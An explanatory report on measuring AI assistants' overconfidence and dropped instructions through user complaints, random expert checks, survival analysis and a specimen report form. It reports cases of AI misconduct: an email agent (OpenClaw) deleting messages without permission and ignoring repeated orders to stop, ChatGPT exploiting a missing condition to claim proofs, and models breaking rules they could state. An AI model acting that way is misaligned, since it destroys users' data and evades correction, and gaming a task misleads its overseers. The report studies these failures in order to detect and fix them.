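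Asking for the correct answer, ideally with a source, helps the company rule out false alarms. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer even when it was right. So some complaints about overconfidence will come from people who were wrong themselves. The traveller could settle hers by citing a history of Parliament that gives 1927.

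With confirmed errors and the total number of answers, a company can calculate a minimum error rate. Fifty confirmed errors in 10,000 answers mean that at least 0.5% were wrong. That is consistent with a stated confidence of 90%, at which about 1,000 errors would be expected. But if the model's stated confidence was 99.9%, only about ten would be expected, so the 50 errors show that it was overconfident. Complaints alone can therefore reveal overconfidence when stated confidence is close to 100%. At 90%, they would have to cover more than a tenth of all answers, far more than any feedback button collects.

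### Asking users later

Instead of relying on volunteers, a company can choose answers at random and later ask the people who received them whether they turned out to be right. The CDC's v-safe survey also contacted people at fixed intervals, though they had signed up for it. Many dropped instructions go unreported because users don't choose to report them, and asking users directly avoids this problem. But users who never find out that an answer was wrong, like the traveller, would still say it was fine.

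Follow-up questions work best when events show the user whether the answer was right. A programmer knows within minutes whether a command ran. Someone who asked for a court's email address may find out within days whether it worked, and someone who asked about a tax deduction may have to wait a year. Jones and colleagues mention two further problems: some outcomes have many causes, as when an employer rejects a job application that an assistant helped to write, and some questions never get a clear answer.

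The replies will also be biased if people mainly check the answers they doubt, because an assistant's most convincing errors would then be the least likely to appear. Complaints have the same problem, probably to a greater degree. People should be able to reply "I never found out", and the company should report how many do. If 80% choose that reply, the other 20% are a poor basis for estimating accuracy.

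For some questions, however, the user is the best or only source. No expert can say whether the assistant correctly described a noise in someone's car, but the owner can after a visit to the garage.

### Checking answers chosen at random

For most factual questions, the company doesn't need the user at all. It can do the following:

1. Sort a month's answers by how confident they sound.
2. Draw a random sample from each level of confidence, without looking at complaints or ratings.
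3. Have experts find the correct answer to each question, and only then compare it with the assistant's.
4. Compare the share of right answers at each level with the confidence expressed.

The order in the third step matters. If a model can talk students out of answers they were 95% sure of, a fluent explanation may also influence experts, especially near the edge of their field.

The sample needn't be large. If *n* is the number of answers checked and *a* the true accuracy, the standard error is

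$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{400}} = 0.015$$

With 400 checked answers at 90% accuracy, the measured accuracy will usually fall within three percentage points of the truth. This margin is almost the same whether the 400 come from 10,000 answers or ten million. The experts would find about 360 right answers from the calibrated model in the table and about 280 from the overconfident one, a clear difference even though the two models had received the same number of complaints.

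Smaller calibration errors take more checks to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that answers given with 90% confidence are right only 88% of the time, the company would need to check about 1,900 of them. Mistakes by the experts could also produce a gap of about that size. If they mark 3% of right answers wrong and 3% of wrong answers right, a perfectly calibrated model will appear to be right 87.6% of the time instead of 90%. Having two experts check each answer independently would reduce this error but double the number of checks. Separate results for five levels of confidence and twenty subjects, with 400 answers in each group, would require 40,000 checks even with one expert per answer.

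Small samples give imprecise estimates of overconfidence. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, ChatGPT gave itself an 80% to 89% chance of solving each of eight problems, and solved three of them. That is a success rate of 37.5%, with a standard error of 17 percentage points. The result is enough to show overconfidence, but too imprecise to tell whether the true rate is nearer 20% or 50%.

A verified sample also makes the complaints easier to interpret. Once the company knows that 10% of the first model's confident answers are wrong, it can calculate that the 50 complaints represent 5% of its errors. For the second model, the same number of complaints represents 1.7%. The company can use this measured flagging rate instead of the assumption that Morandi and Viswanathan needed. It must measure the rate again after every major update, because a change in the model's tone could alter it.

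### What complaints add to a sample

A random sample mostly contains common questions. Suppose one answer in a thousand concerns tenants' rights in a particular country, and the assistant gets 40% of these wrong while sounding certain. A sample of 400 answers has a 67% chance of containing none on this topic. Even if it included one or two, nobody would see a pattern. But if the assistant gives a million answers a day, 1,000 of them are on this topic and 400 are wrong. If users flag 5% of those errors, the company gets 20 complaints a day about the same topic.

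Dai and colleagues argue that users of a system know things its makers don't, both from their own lives and from the settings in which they use it. For example, a tenants' adviser would recognise a repealed law at once. The experiments by Jones and colleagues partly support this. Each student's first conversation, before the model had any track record, was about a question the student had answered confidently. When the model argued against that answer, the student came round to its view 84% of the time when the model was right and 57% when it was wrong. This difference disappeared for the questions students knew least about. Complaints are therefore most informative when they come from people who know the subject, and companies should expect few from beginners, who may need protection most.

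Complaints can also point to wordings and situations that the sample wasn't designed to cover. A user might notice that the assistant becomes more certain each time she repeats her question, or that it hedges in English but not in Portuguese. Experts will miss the first problem if they check only single answers, and the second if they check only English ones.

None of this establishes how common a problem is. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of Reddit posts in which reports of using ChatGPT for emotional support seemed to grow substantially after the release of GPT-4o. They add that without data on actual use, posts can't show how common such use was. Complaints about tenancy law answers have the same limit, but a company also has the conversations that nobody complained about. It can draw 400 confident answers about tenancy law at random from all its conversations and have a lawyer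 check them. If only 240 are right, the company has found a serious calibration failure that neither the complaints nor the general sample could have established.

### Questions without a known answer

This method fails when nobody can establish the correct answer. If the answer is only delayed, as when an assistant says that a bill will probably pass, the company can record the forecast and wait. Other questions are difficult even for experts. Khaitan and colleagues had a computer check the proofs that ChatGPT produced, which shows whether a proof is valid but not whether it answers the intended question. In two cases, ChatGPT exploited the fact that the written version of the problem left out a condition. The researchers had to understand the original problems to decide that these weren't successes.

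Many everyday questions never get an answer that everyone accepts, such as why an empire fell, whether a friend meant to insult the user, or which party's policy would do more for housing. The company could ask several experts and see whether they agree. If they split evenly and the assistant presents one view as settled fact, it sounds more certain than the evidence allows. But experts can agree and still be wrong, and there are no experts to ask about what the friend meant.

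The company can also test whether the assistant answers consistently. Suppose it asks the same yes-or-no question 100 times, and the assistant says yes 60 times and no 40 times, without ever expressing doubt. Whichever answer is correct, at most 60 of the replies can be right, so the assistant's certainty is unjustified. Researchers have also compared a model's wording with its internal signs of confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and adjusts its stated confidence to match.

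These tests detect an assistant that sounds more certain than it is, but not one that is consistently certain and wrong, such as one that told every traveller 1913.

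## What would it take for user reports to reveal dropped instructions?

A dropped instruction is easier to prove than overconfidence, because the conversation contains both the instruction and the answer that breaks it. The hard part is getting both to someone who can work out why the system dropped the instruction.

### How often assistants drop instructions

In the best-known experiment on long conversations, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025) cut 600 tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. The 15 models did 39% worse on average than when they received the whole task at once. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, the models did about 95% as well as with the original wording, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several turns. The models, which included GPT-4.1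 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old. The experiment tested whether a model can assemble a task from scattered details, whereas the student gave her whole rule about sources at the start.

Several recent models follow an instruction quite well as long as it remains in their context, the text they read before answering. This casts some doubt on fading attention, the explanation that early research gave for instruction drift and that *DIAL* (2026) still offers. Under that explanation, a model gives less weight to the start of a conversation as the conversation gets longer.

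*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* gave seven models a rule and later checked whether they did the next task and obeyed the rule. On average, they managed both 91% of the time at turn 3 and 90% at turn 12. Results varied much more between models than between turns. DeepSeek V4 Flash never failed, while GPT-5.4 succeeded 94% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 62%. In a further test, the other six models complied 94% of the time at turn 12 and 90% at turn 50, a much smaller decline than Canaverde and colleagues found with mostly smaller models. The samples are small, and at least one published figure can't be right, because Gemini's reported score of 54% at turn 12 is impossible with 25 conversations.

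An AI system is more likely to drop instructions when its harness compacts the conversation into a summary. In the 44 real programming sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, the next summary left out 19% of the 269 requirements that users had stated. It left out 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The student's rule about sources is an instruction about how to work.

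In their programming benchmark, the prompt explicitly asked the model to keep such constraints in its summary. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries still omitted an average of 2.7 of the three rules against cheating, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses. They inserted rules into long conversations, which mostly small, open models then compacted. The summaries kept 17% of the rules on average. Some of these conversations consisted of more than a hundred chats joined end to end, which makes a rule easy to overlook. But when the researchers used programming tasks that already contained rules, no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

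A summary is so likely to lose rules partly because the model writes it before it knows the next request. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that in Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, each new summary builds on the previous one. Once a summary drops the student's rule, later summaries can't recover it unless she repeats it.

### Whether users notice

Nobody seems to have measured directly how often users notice a dropped instruction. *A paradox of AI fluency* comes closest. It used Claude to sort about 21,000 ChatGPT conversations by how skilfully the user worked with the AI. Among the most skilled users, 64% of conversations contained a failure, and 59% of those failures drew a visible reaction. Among the least skilled, the figures were 24% and 12%. Failures that drew a visible reaction therefore occurred in about 38 of every 100 conversations in the first group and 3 in the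 second. Part of this gap results from how the conversations were sorted, because Claude treated pushing back as a sign of skill.

Users who complain during a conversation often complain about forgetting. *PersonaForge* (2026) searched sessions with AI agents for phrases people use to correct mistakes, and found them in 38.7% of the sessions with several user turns. About 7,000 corrections concerned lost context and 714 concerned ignored instructions, compared with 316 for hallucination. A dropped instruction could fall under either of the first two labels. These counts exclude dropped instructions that nobody noticed, but they suggest companies could learn a lot about forgetting from what users already type.

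### Why a thumbs-down fits badly

Recognizing a dropped instruction requires comparing the response with the earlier message that gave the instruction, but a thumbs-down is attached only to the response. An employee who saw only the eleventh answer the student received and her thumbs-down would look for a mistake in the citation and find none. If the company trained a model on the rating without the first turn, it would teach the model to avoid a correct and relevant citation.

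A rejection also doesn't show where a conversation went wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a flight after 6 p.m. and an assistant that interprets this as before 6 p.m. The user may answer several more questions before the assistant suggests a flight. Her rejection of that flight doesn't show which of her answers the assistant misinterpreted.

Even when a user writes a correction, the way it is categorized can hide that she is repeating an earlier instruction. *SWE-chat* (2026), the collection of programming sessions that Salle and colleagues used, labels a message a "correction" when the user supplies missing information or redirects the work. If the student repeated her rule, her message would probably get the same label as one from a user mentioning a requirement for the first time.

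Companies can't find dropped instructions by searching their transcripts for keywords because, as *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) points out, no particular word marks them. A person or a language model has to check the answer against the instruction.

### What a report must contain

To establish that the assistant dropped an instruction, and to have a chance of finding out why, an investigator needs six things:

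| Information | In the student's case | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction, word for word | Cite only papers from the folder | To judge what it allowed and how long it was meant to last |
| The turn where the user gave it | 1 | To measure how long it lasted |
| The first answer that broke it | 11 | To see what happened just before |
| Later messages that might override it | None | To rule out a change of mind |
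| Whether it was still in the model's context | She can't tell | To separate a fault in the harness from one in the model |
| The product version, including the harness | She may know only the model's name | To compare versions and reproduce the failure |

The student only has to identify the instruction and say that she still wanted the assistant to follow it. The company can find the rest if it has kept the right records. It should look for the first breach itself, because users report the breach they notice, which may come later. If the student had noticed an outside paper at turn 25 and reported that, an engineer would look for the cause 14 turns after the first breach.

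The ordinary transcript may not show whether the instruction was still in the model's context. The student can scroll up and see her rule even if the harness has removed it from that context. The company therefore has to save every summary, or the exact text the model received at each turn. The model's name isn't enough to identify the version either. The 2026 bug that made Claude Code discard its reasoning was in software that Anthropic had built around the model.

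An investigator also has to check that the instruction was meant to last. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* contrasts "Find a Spanish restaurant", a single request, with an instruction to recommend only Spanish restaurants for the rest of the search, which applies until the user changes or cancels it. The instruction must also be possible to follow at every turn, which the student's rule wouldn't be if her folder contained nothing on her eleventh question.

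### How long instructions last

Medical researchers measure how long patients survive after a diagnosis. The same mathematics can describe how long an instruction survives before the assistant first breaks it. If the chance of a first breach is *h* at every turn, the share of instructions still unbroken after *t* turns is

$$S(t) = (1-h)^t$$

If an AI system has a 2% chance of dropping an instruction at each turn, 55% of instructions last 30 turns, compared with 40% if the chance is 3%. That one-percentage-point difference would be very hard to notice in a single answer, but by turn 30 it means the system has dropped the instructions of 15 more users in every 100.

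Most conversations don't last 30 turns. If a conversation ends at turn 10 with the instruction intact, we know it lasted ten turns but not how much longer it would have lasted. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Here is an invented record of 1,000 conversations with a 2% risk of dropping the instruction at each turn. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume users stop only after turn 10, 20 or 30.

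| Turns | Instructions intact at the start | Dropped during these turns | Conversations that end with the instruction intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1,000 | 183 | 417 |
| 11–20 | 400 | 73 | 227 |
| 21–30 | 100 | 18 | 82 |

The assistant dropped 274 of the 1,000 instructions. Concluding that the other 73% lasted 30 turns would overstate survival, because 644 conversations ended before their instructions had been in place for 30 turns. Leaving out those 644 gives an even worse estimate. Only 82 of the remaining 356 instructions lasted 30 turns, or 23%, which is too low because the calculation excludes instructions the assistant was still following when the conversation ended but counts every one it dropped.

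The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies to the safety of AI conversations. For each period *i*, it divides the number of failures, *d*, by the number of conversations still at risk, *n*, and then multiplies the shares that survived:

$$\hat{S} = \prod_i \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right) = \frac{817}{1{,}000} \times \frac{327}{400} \times \frac{82}{100} \approx 55\%$$

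Each conversation counts for as long as it lasted. If the user cancels the instruction, the observation ends there without a breach. If she repeats it, the company should start a new count, because the assistant now has a more recent copy of it to follow.

The method assumes that conversations that stop would have had the same risk of a dropped instruction as those that continue. This may be wrong. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that users became less satisfied as their conversations got longer. If users leave when they sense that the assistant is becoming unreliable, the remaining conversations will make instructions seem to last longer than they do.

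The risk also won't be the same at every turn. *One Battle After Another* (2025) plotted how many simulated conversations were still going at each turn. A conversation ended when the simulated user ran out of patience. Half the conversations with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had ended by about turn 15, and half of those with the other models by about turn 10. The instructions kept changing, so these figures don't show how long a single instruction lasts. But the steepest losses came at turns 4–5 and 11–12, which a constant risk wouldn't produce. In a product that compacts long conversations, the risk could be close to zero for 40 turns and then jump. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model that estimates a separate risk for each step, and a company could add a variable for whether the conversation has just been compacted.

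Small errors in checking can badly distort the curve. In Canaverde and colleagues' validation test, the language model they later used as a judge wrongly rejected 11.5% of answers that followed the instruction. If the judge made such errors independently at each turn, only about 2.6% of conversations (0.885³⁰) would get through 30 turns without a false alarm, even if the assistant never broke an instruction. Real errors probably cluster around certain instructions, which would leave more conversations free of false alarms, but a person should still confirm each apparent first breach.

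### Why complaints can't give the curve

Complaints cover only some of the failures and none of the conversations in which nothing went wrong. In the table above, the risk of a dropped instruction is the same throughout, but the assistant drops ten times as many instructions in turns 1–10 as in turns 21–30 because fewer conversations last that long. If users reported the same share of failures at every stage, the company would get ten times as many complaints about the early turns as about the late ones, and might wrongly conclude that instructions are most likely to be dropped at the start.

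Users probably report a larger share of dropped instructions at some stages of a conversation than at others. The student checked the first few citations and then stopped, so she was more likely to catch an early breach than a late one. In other products, users might look most carefully at the final result. As with wrong answers, the company can't tell a low risk from a low reporting rate until it checks a random sample of conversations. It can then compare the complaints with that sample to see at which turns users tend to miss the failure.

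### Separating the possible causes

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, let an AI agent called OpenClaw work on her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. In her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she explained that her inbox was so large that it triggered a compaction, which lost her instruction.

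Her account contains most of what an investigator would want, including the exact instruction and a likely cause. But Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports a suspicion that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all those she could find, but might have missed something. She also told the agent several times to stop, and it carried on. Losing the original instruction can't by itself explain why the agent didn't obey the new ones. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her explanation in an entry created almost four months later, but a database editor has no way to test it.

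A company with the full records could test four explanations:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The harness removed the instruction | Read what the model received just before the breach, then restore the instruction and replay | The instruction was missing, and restoring it makes breaches rarer |
| The model ignored it | Copy the conversation at that point; repeat the request in one copy and ask for the rule in the other | The model states the rule correctly but breaks it |
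| The user changed it | Remove the later message that may have cancelled it, and replay | Breaches become rarer, and the user confirms that she had changed her mind |
| It was ambiguous | Ask several people what the instruction allows, without showing them the disputed answer | They disagree, and clearer wording makes breaches rarer |

The company has to run each replay many times, because two runs without a breach are almost no evidence that the user was wrong. If the assistant breaks the instruction at that point only 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance of seeing no breach in 50 runs. It takes about 150 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

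**Removal by the harness.** Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's problem with a simulated inbox and a small open model. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without permission before the compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. The compaction summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails without permission in 28 of those (37%), compared with two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%).

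When the researchers repeated the rule in the next message, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Missing text can't explain those 13, since the agent had the rule in front of it. The summary may have misled the agent in another way. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails, when Yue's counterpart had asked only for suggestions. An investigator who stopped after finding the rule missing would have overlooked this second problem.

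**The model may ignore the instruction.** The test with two copies comes from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*. The researchers asked for the rule in a separate copy so that the question wouldn't remind the model to obey it. In 70 of 79 failures, the model could state the rule it had just broken.

Some of those models may never have been able to follow the rule. At turn 50, the six models always recalled rules about numbers but followed them only 79% of the time, and all five failures involved counting something within the answer. The company can check for this by giving the model the same rule and request in a new conversation. If it fails there too, the problem is mostly the difficulty of the task rather than the length of the conversation.

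Repeating an instruction can help whether the model ignored it or the harness removed it, so an improvement after a reminder doesn't show which happened. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested formatting rules in single messages, where nothing had been removed. Compliance fell by 2% to 21% when the model also had another task to do, and a prominent reminder brought it back to 90% to 100%. To find the cause, the investigator also has to check what the model received.

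What looks like a dropped instruction may reflect the user's change of mind. If the student had written at turn 8, "Find me something more recent," she might have meant a more recent paper in the folder or from anywhere. If removing that message stops the breaches, it probably led the assistant to look outside the folder, but only she knows whether she intended that.

Real reversals may be uncommon. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) found a message that contradicted the user's earlier wishes in only four of 75 conversations in which people developed their ideas with an AI. The rate may differ in other kinds of work, and it may be higher among reported cases because users who forget they changed their minds are likely to complain.

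**Ambiguity.** Some apparent forgetting starts with a misunderstanding. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the decline Laban and colleagues found comes from a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than from models being unable to do the tasks. To check for this, the company could replay the conversation from the start with the student's rule changed to "For the rest of this conversation, cite only papers in this folder, and tell me if none fits".

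Clearer wording can also hide a fault in the harness. Wang and colleagues found that calling a rule important, or saying it applied for the rest of the session, usually made it more likely to survive compaction. With one summary prompt, marking the rule as important raised its survival rate from 9% to 22%. An investigator who only tried the new wording might blame the student for being unclear, even though the summary had dropped her rule.

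The company needs to know the cause because the repairs differ. For rules lost in compaction, Wang and colleagues had a small model copy each lasting instruction into a separate list, which the harness added to the summary. The list kept over 90% of the rules, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96% in tests with two possible answers. But an outdated list can make a model follow a rule that the user has replaced. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, models reminded of a replaced rule followed it in 74% of cases, and updating the list reduced this to zero. If users could see the list, the student might notice that her rule was missing before the assistant broke it.

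## What should the report form ask, and how should the answers be sorted?

Most of the evidence about a dropped instruction or an overconfident answer is already in the company's records. A report form only has to collect what the user alone knows: what she noticed, what she had believed, how she found the problem, and what happened as a result.

### A specimen form

The form below opens when a user presses thumbs-down or "Report a problem" on any answer, new or old. The thumbs-down counts immediately. Everything else is optional, and the company receives it only when the user presses "Send".

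| | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What happened? | Text box |
| 2 | Before you found the problem, how sure were you that this answer was right and did what you had asked? | Certain; fairly sure; unsure; I saw the problem straight away |
| 3 | How did you find it? | I could see it in the answer; I checked; it failed when I used it; I came across it later; someone told me; other |
| 4 | What happened because of it? Choose all that apply. | Nothing; I believed something false; I lost time; I lost money; it affected my work or studies; someone was hurt or upset; other |
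| 5 | Do any of these describe the problem? Choose all that apply. | Wrong or misleading; sounded too certain; stopped following an earlier instruction; left something out; refused; offensive or harmful; technical problem; something else |
| 6 | What may we look at? | Only my replies; this answer; the conversation up to this answer. Separate box: you may contact me about this |

Two options in question 5 lead to a short follow-up question. If the user chooses "wrong or misleading", the form asks, "What is the right answer, and where did you find it?" If she chooses "stopped following an earlier instruction", the form asks her to tap the message with the instruction and say whether she still wanted the assistant to follow it.

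Someone who types 40 words a minute needs 30 seconds for a 20-word description. Five taps at six seconds each take another 30 seconds. The extra questions add perhaps 15 seconds. These are guesses, and many people type more slowly on a phone.

Suppose the traveller sees the right date on a museum sign a month later, and the student's supervisor notices the paper from outside the folder. They might reply as follows:

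| | Traveller | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It said Parliament first sat in Canberra in 1913. It was 1927. | I told it to use only my folder and it cited a paper that isn't in there. |
| 2 | Certain | Certain |
| 3 | I came across it later | Someone told me |
| 4 | I believed something false | It affected my work or studies |
| 5 | Wrong or misleading | Stopped following an earlier instruction |
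| Extra | 1927, museum sign | Message 1; yes, I still wanted it |

The traveller doesn't choose "sounded too certain", and many people in her position wouldn't think to. Her reply to question 2 is enough for the company, which can see that the assistant didn't hedge.

The open question comes first because a list can influence what people mention. In *Eliciting harms data from trial participants*, Allen, Barnes and colleagues (2011) asked people in drug trials in South Africa and Tanzania about their health, first with a general question and then with a checklist, and interviewed some of those whose answers differed. Each step brought out more information, and the wording affected what people recognised as relevant. Asking in this order shows what users report without prompting, and those replies stay comparable when the company changes its list, as long as nobody rewords question 1.

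The form's questions shouldn't suggest a cause. *Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs*, a survey of how researchers question trial participants, found that some researchers asked how people had been feeling, while others asked whether a child had suffered a serious side effect "from the drug". Asking "Was the assistant overconfident?" would suggest a cause in the same way as the second question.

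A question as broad as "What happened?" will get some useless replies, such as "wrong". Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that broad or ambiguous reporting requirements can discourage people from reporting or fill a system with poor data. They are writing about laws, but the risk is similar here. Structured questions help. *Development and feasibility testing of the taVNS adverse events questionnaire* reviewed 71 studies of a treatment that stimulates a nerve through the ear, and found that those with structured questionnaires had the most detailed and comparable data on side effects. The specimen uses both broad and structured questions and stores the replies separately.

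### What the product can fill in

In an American experiment called ASTER, doctors who stopped a patient's drug saw a few short questions about whether a side effect was the reason. Software filled in the rest of the report from the patient's health record. *MIHARI project, a preceding study of MID-NET* states that doctors could report within 60 seconds, compared with 34 minutes by fax, and that 91% of the participants had reported nothing the year before. *Testing the Feasibility of a Digital Point of Care Solution* (Powell, Kara and colleagues, 2024) points out that this 91% was only 21 of 23 people.

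An AI product could offer its report form at a similar moment, when a user retypes an earlier instruction. A small link could read "Report that it forgot this" and open the form with both messages attached. This would catch some of the cases where experienced users repeat a dropped instruction without reporting the problem. The link should be easy to ignore, since people also repeat themselves for other reasons.

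With the user's permission, the product can add:

- the answer and the conversation that led to it
- the versions of the model and the harness, the reasoning setting, the type of server, and any experiment running on that account
- the exact text the model received, including any summary of earlier turns
- the times of the answer and the report
- a score for how certain the answer sounds

The technical details should all date from when the assistant wrote the answer. Powell and colleagues cite an analysis of drug reports compiled from electronic records. In more than half of them, the laboratory results dated from before the patient took the drug, sometimes years before. An AI company could easily make the opposite mistake. If the traveller reports the answer from April in May, a badly designed form will attach the model version running in May.

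Conversations can contain private details unrelated to the complaint. Most of the eBay users Frik and colleagues interviewed thought a record of the session could help solve the problem, but one disliked sending it, partly because it was unclear how far back it went. The form should show exactly what it will send and let users remove messages. Someone who shares no messages should still be able to submit the form answers and version numbers. In the student's case, staff would also need every turn from the first to the eleventh.

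Some questions only make sense after someone has read the report. In the pilot by Powell and colleagues, software searched health records for possible side effects, and drug-safety experts sent the doctors questions written for each case. One patient on a blood thinner had bleeding around the brain. When the experts asked about accidents, the doctor confirmed a recent fall, but the injury wasn't near the bleed, so they could rule out the fall as the cause. A general form would need dozens of questions to cover such details, so the specimen form asks for permission to contact the user instead. Few users may reply, though. Of the 43,140 clinicians who saw the pilot's invitation, 1,009 enrolled, and the experts completed only two exchanges.

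### Separate lists for observation, cause and consequence

Once the report arrives, staff or a model should code it on three lists:

| List | Who chooses the code | Traveller | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user observed | Coder, from her words and the conversation | False statement without a hedge | Lasting instruction broken without warning |
| Suspected cause | Investigator, who marks it known, suspected or unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
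| Consequence | Coder, from her replies | False belief | Lower mark |

With a single list of incident types, the coder has to choose one type even when an event fits two. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* used a list of 13 types, in which infections appear beside clinical procedures and infrastructure. Its example of an infection is one caused by gauze left in a wound. Whether the hospital files this under infections or procedures, its count for the other type will be one too low. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review, describes a hospital system that avoids the choice by filing one event under several types of error.

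Observation, cause and consequence should each have their own list of codes. With 12 observations, six causes and seven consequences, three separate lists need 25 entries in total, whereas a single list of every combination would need 504, which is too many to use. Separate lists also let an investigator correct the cause without changing the other codes. Each list should keep narrow codes under the broad ones, like the code that let the British regulator count reports of electric shock sensations from paroxetine.

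Coders will disagree about how to classify some reports. In *What can patients tell us about the quality and safety*, clinicians reviewed 1,155 problems reported by British hospital patients and classified 406 (35%) as safety incidents. The reviewers agreed on 62% of the initial classifications, which the paper calls good, but a second reader would still often have chosen a different code. The database should therefore record who or what assigned each code, when, and under which version of the code list, and keep the user's original wording unchanged.

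### New categories and old reports

Keeping the verbatim allows a company to apply a new category to old reports. Software can do much of the work. Boxley, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023), in *A text mining approach to categorize patient safety event reports*, trained models on 3,861 medication reports that people had already labelled, so that the models could sort others from their text. An AI company could use these rules:

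1. Every week, someone reads all the reports coded "other" and a random 50 from each common code. An unfamiliar failure may be sitting under a code that roughly fits.
2. Staff propose a new code when three unrelated users describe the same thing and no existing code preserves what is distinctive about it. One report is enough if the consequence was serious.
3. Two people separately apply the draft definition to 50 reports. If they disagree on more than ten, they rewrite it.
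4. Before anyone compares counts over time, staff recode the past year's reports from the verbatim.
5. Nobody deletes a code or gives an old code a new meaning. Retired codes stay in the database with their dates.

The exact numbers are open to debate. A low threshold for new codes does little harm, because staff can always merge two codes again.

In an invented example, a company adds a code for dropped instructions on 1 June:

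| Code | May, as first coded | June | May, recoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 1,000 | 900 | 902 |
| Other | 200 | 120 | 123 |
| Stopped following an earlier instruction | No such code | 180 | 175 |

After recoding, the two months are almost identical. Anyone who compared only the first two columns would wrongly conclude that inaccurate answers had become 10% less common and that a new fault had appeared in June. A company with too many reports to recode can recode a random sample.

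Recoding can't correct for a change in the form itself. When users see a new option in question 5, some will report failures they would have ignored in May. To measure this, the company can show the old options to a random tenth of users for another three months and compare the two groups.

Sidhu and colleagues list the conflict between keeping categories current and keeping them comparable over time among their open problems. A list of AI methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other", but continually revising the list makes it impossible to compare one year with the next. Keeping reporters' exact words solves only part of this problem, because nobody can recover a detail that a reporter didn't mention.

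### Comparison with two other designs

Frik and colleagues' recommendations support much of the specimen. They advise six to eight short options with "Other" at the end, and a text box that everyone can use. Users should be able to choose several options, and the form should tell them so, because most people who tested the prototype didn't realise they could. Most testers thought eight options was reasonable and preferred "Technical problem" to "There was a technical problem". Many found "misleading" more widely applicable than "unrealistic", so the specimen uses that word.

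Frik and colleagues' design would work less well for the traveller. It puts the options before the text box and doesn't ask what the user believed or how she found the problem. It allows only one form per answer, disables the thumbs after one use, and gives users only a few seconds to withdraw feedback. If the traveller had pressed thumbs-up on the day, she couldn't use the thumbs to report the error a month later. Frik and colleagues disabled them after one use because testers were confused about what a second press would do. A separate "Add a correction" link might avoid that confusion.

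Frik and colleagues also suggest removing or rewording options that few people choose, except those about harm and bias, where even rare reports matter. Options for false certainty and dropped instructions should be kept too, since a low count may only mean that few users notice these problems.

Sidhu and colleagues designed their template for both companies and users to send reports to an outside body. It asks reporters to describe "observable system behaviour" and "avoid causal explanations", and covers causes and effects in separate parts. Reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, and a shared ID links later reports to the first. Unlike the specimen, the template also records how many people were affected, the economic damage and the other systems involved.

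The template has 17 required fields, only one of which is filled in automatically. They include the model's version and the suspected cause, although a reporter can tick "unknown" for the cause. No field covers what the user believed or which earlier instruction the assistant broke, and the traveller would have to file her false belief under "other" in the list of harms. The template is too long for a user who has only a minute, but a company could complete most of it from a batch of confirmed short reports.

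### Objections

Fewer people finish longer forms. Frik and colleagues warn that people who think they have to give details may leave without even registering a thumbs-down. The specimen form records the thumbs-down immediately, so if someone then leaves, the company loses only the details. That loss may be worth accepting. Suppose 1,000 people open a shorter form, 800 finish it, and 5% of their reports contain enough to identify the failure. The company gets 40 useful reports. If only 500 of 1,000 people finish the specimen form but 20% of their reports are useful, it gets 100. However, the people who give up may differ from those who finish. If they are mostly people typing on phones or in a second language, the company will hear less about the failures that affect them.

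More help with writing may make reports more specific without making them much clearer. Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that lets users attach comments to a passage or open a side panel where the model asks what they mean. Twenty people did one writing task with it and another with ordinary ChatGPT. On average, 58% of their feedback messages referred to the goal with FeedbackGPT, compared with 32% with ChatGPT, and 91% were specific enough to act on, compared with 66%. The messages were also more than twice as long. But the share that was clearly worded rose only from 78% to 85%, which could easily be chance, even though participants felt they had expressed themselves better. Some also found FeedbackGPT more tiring. They were improving their own text, so they had more reason to make an effort than someone reporting a fault to a company.

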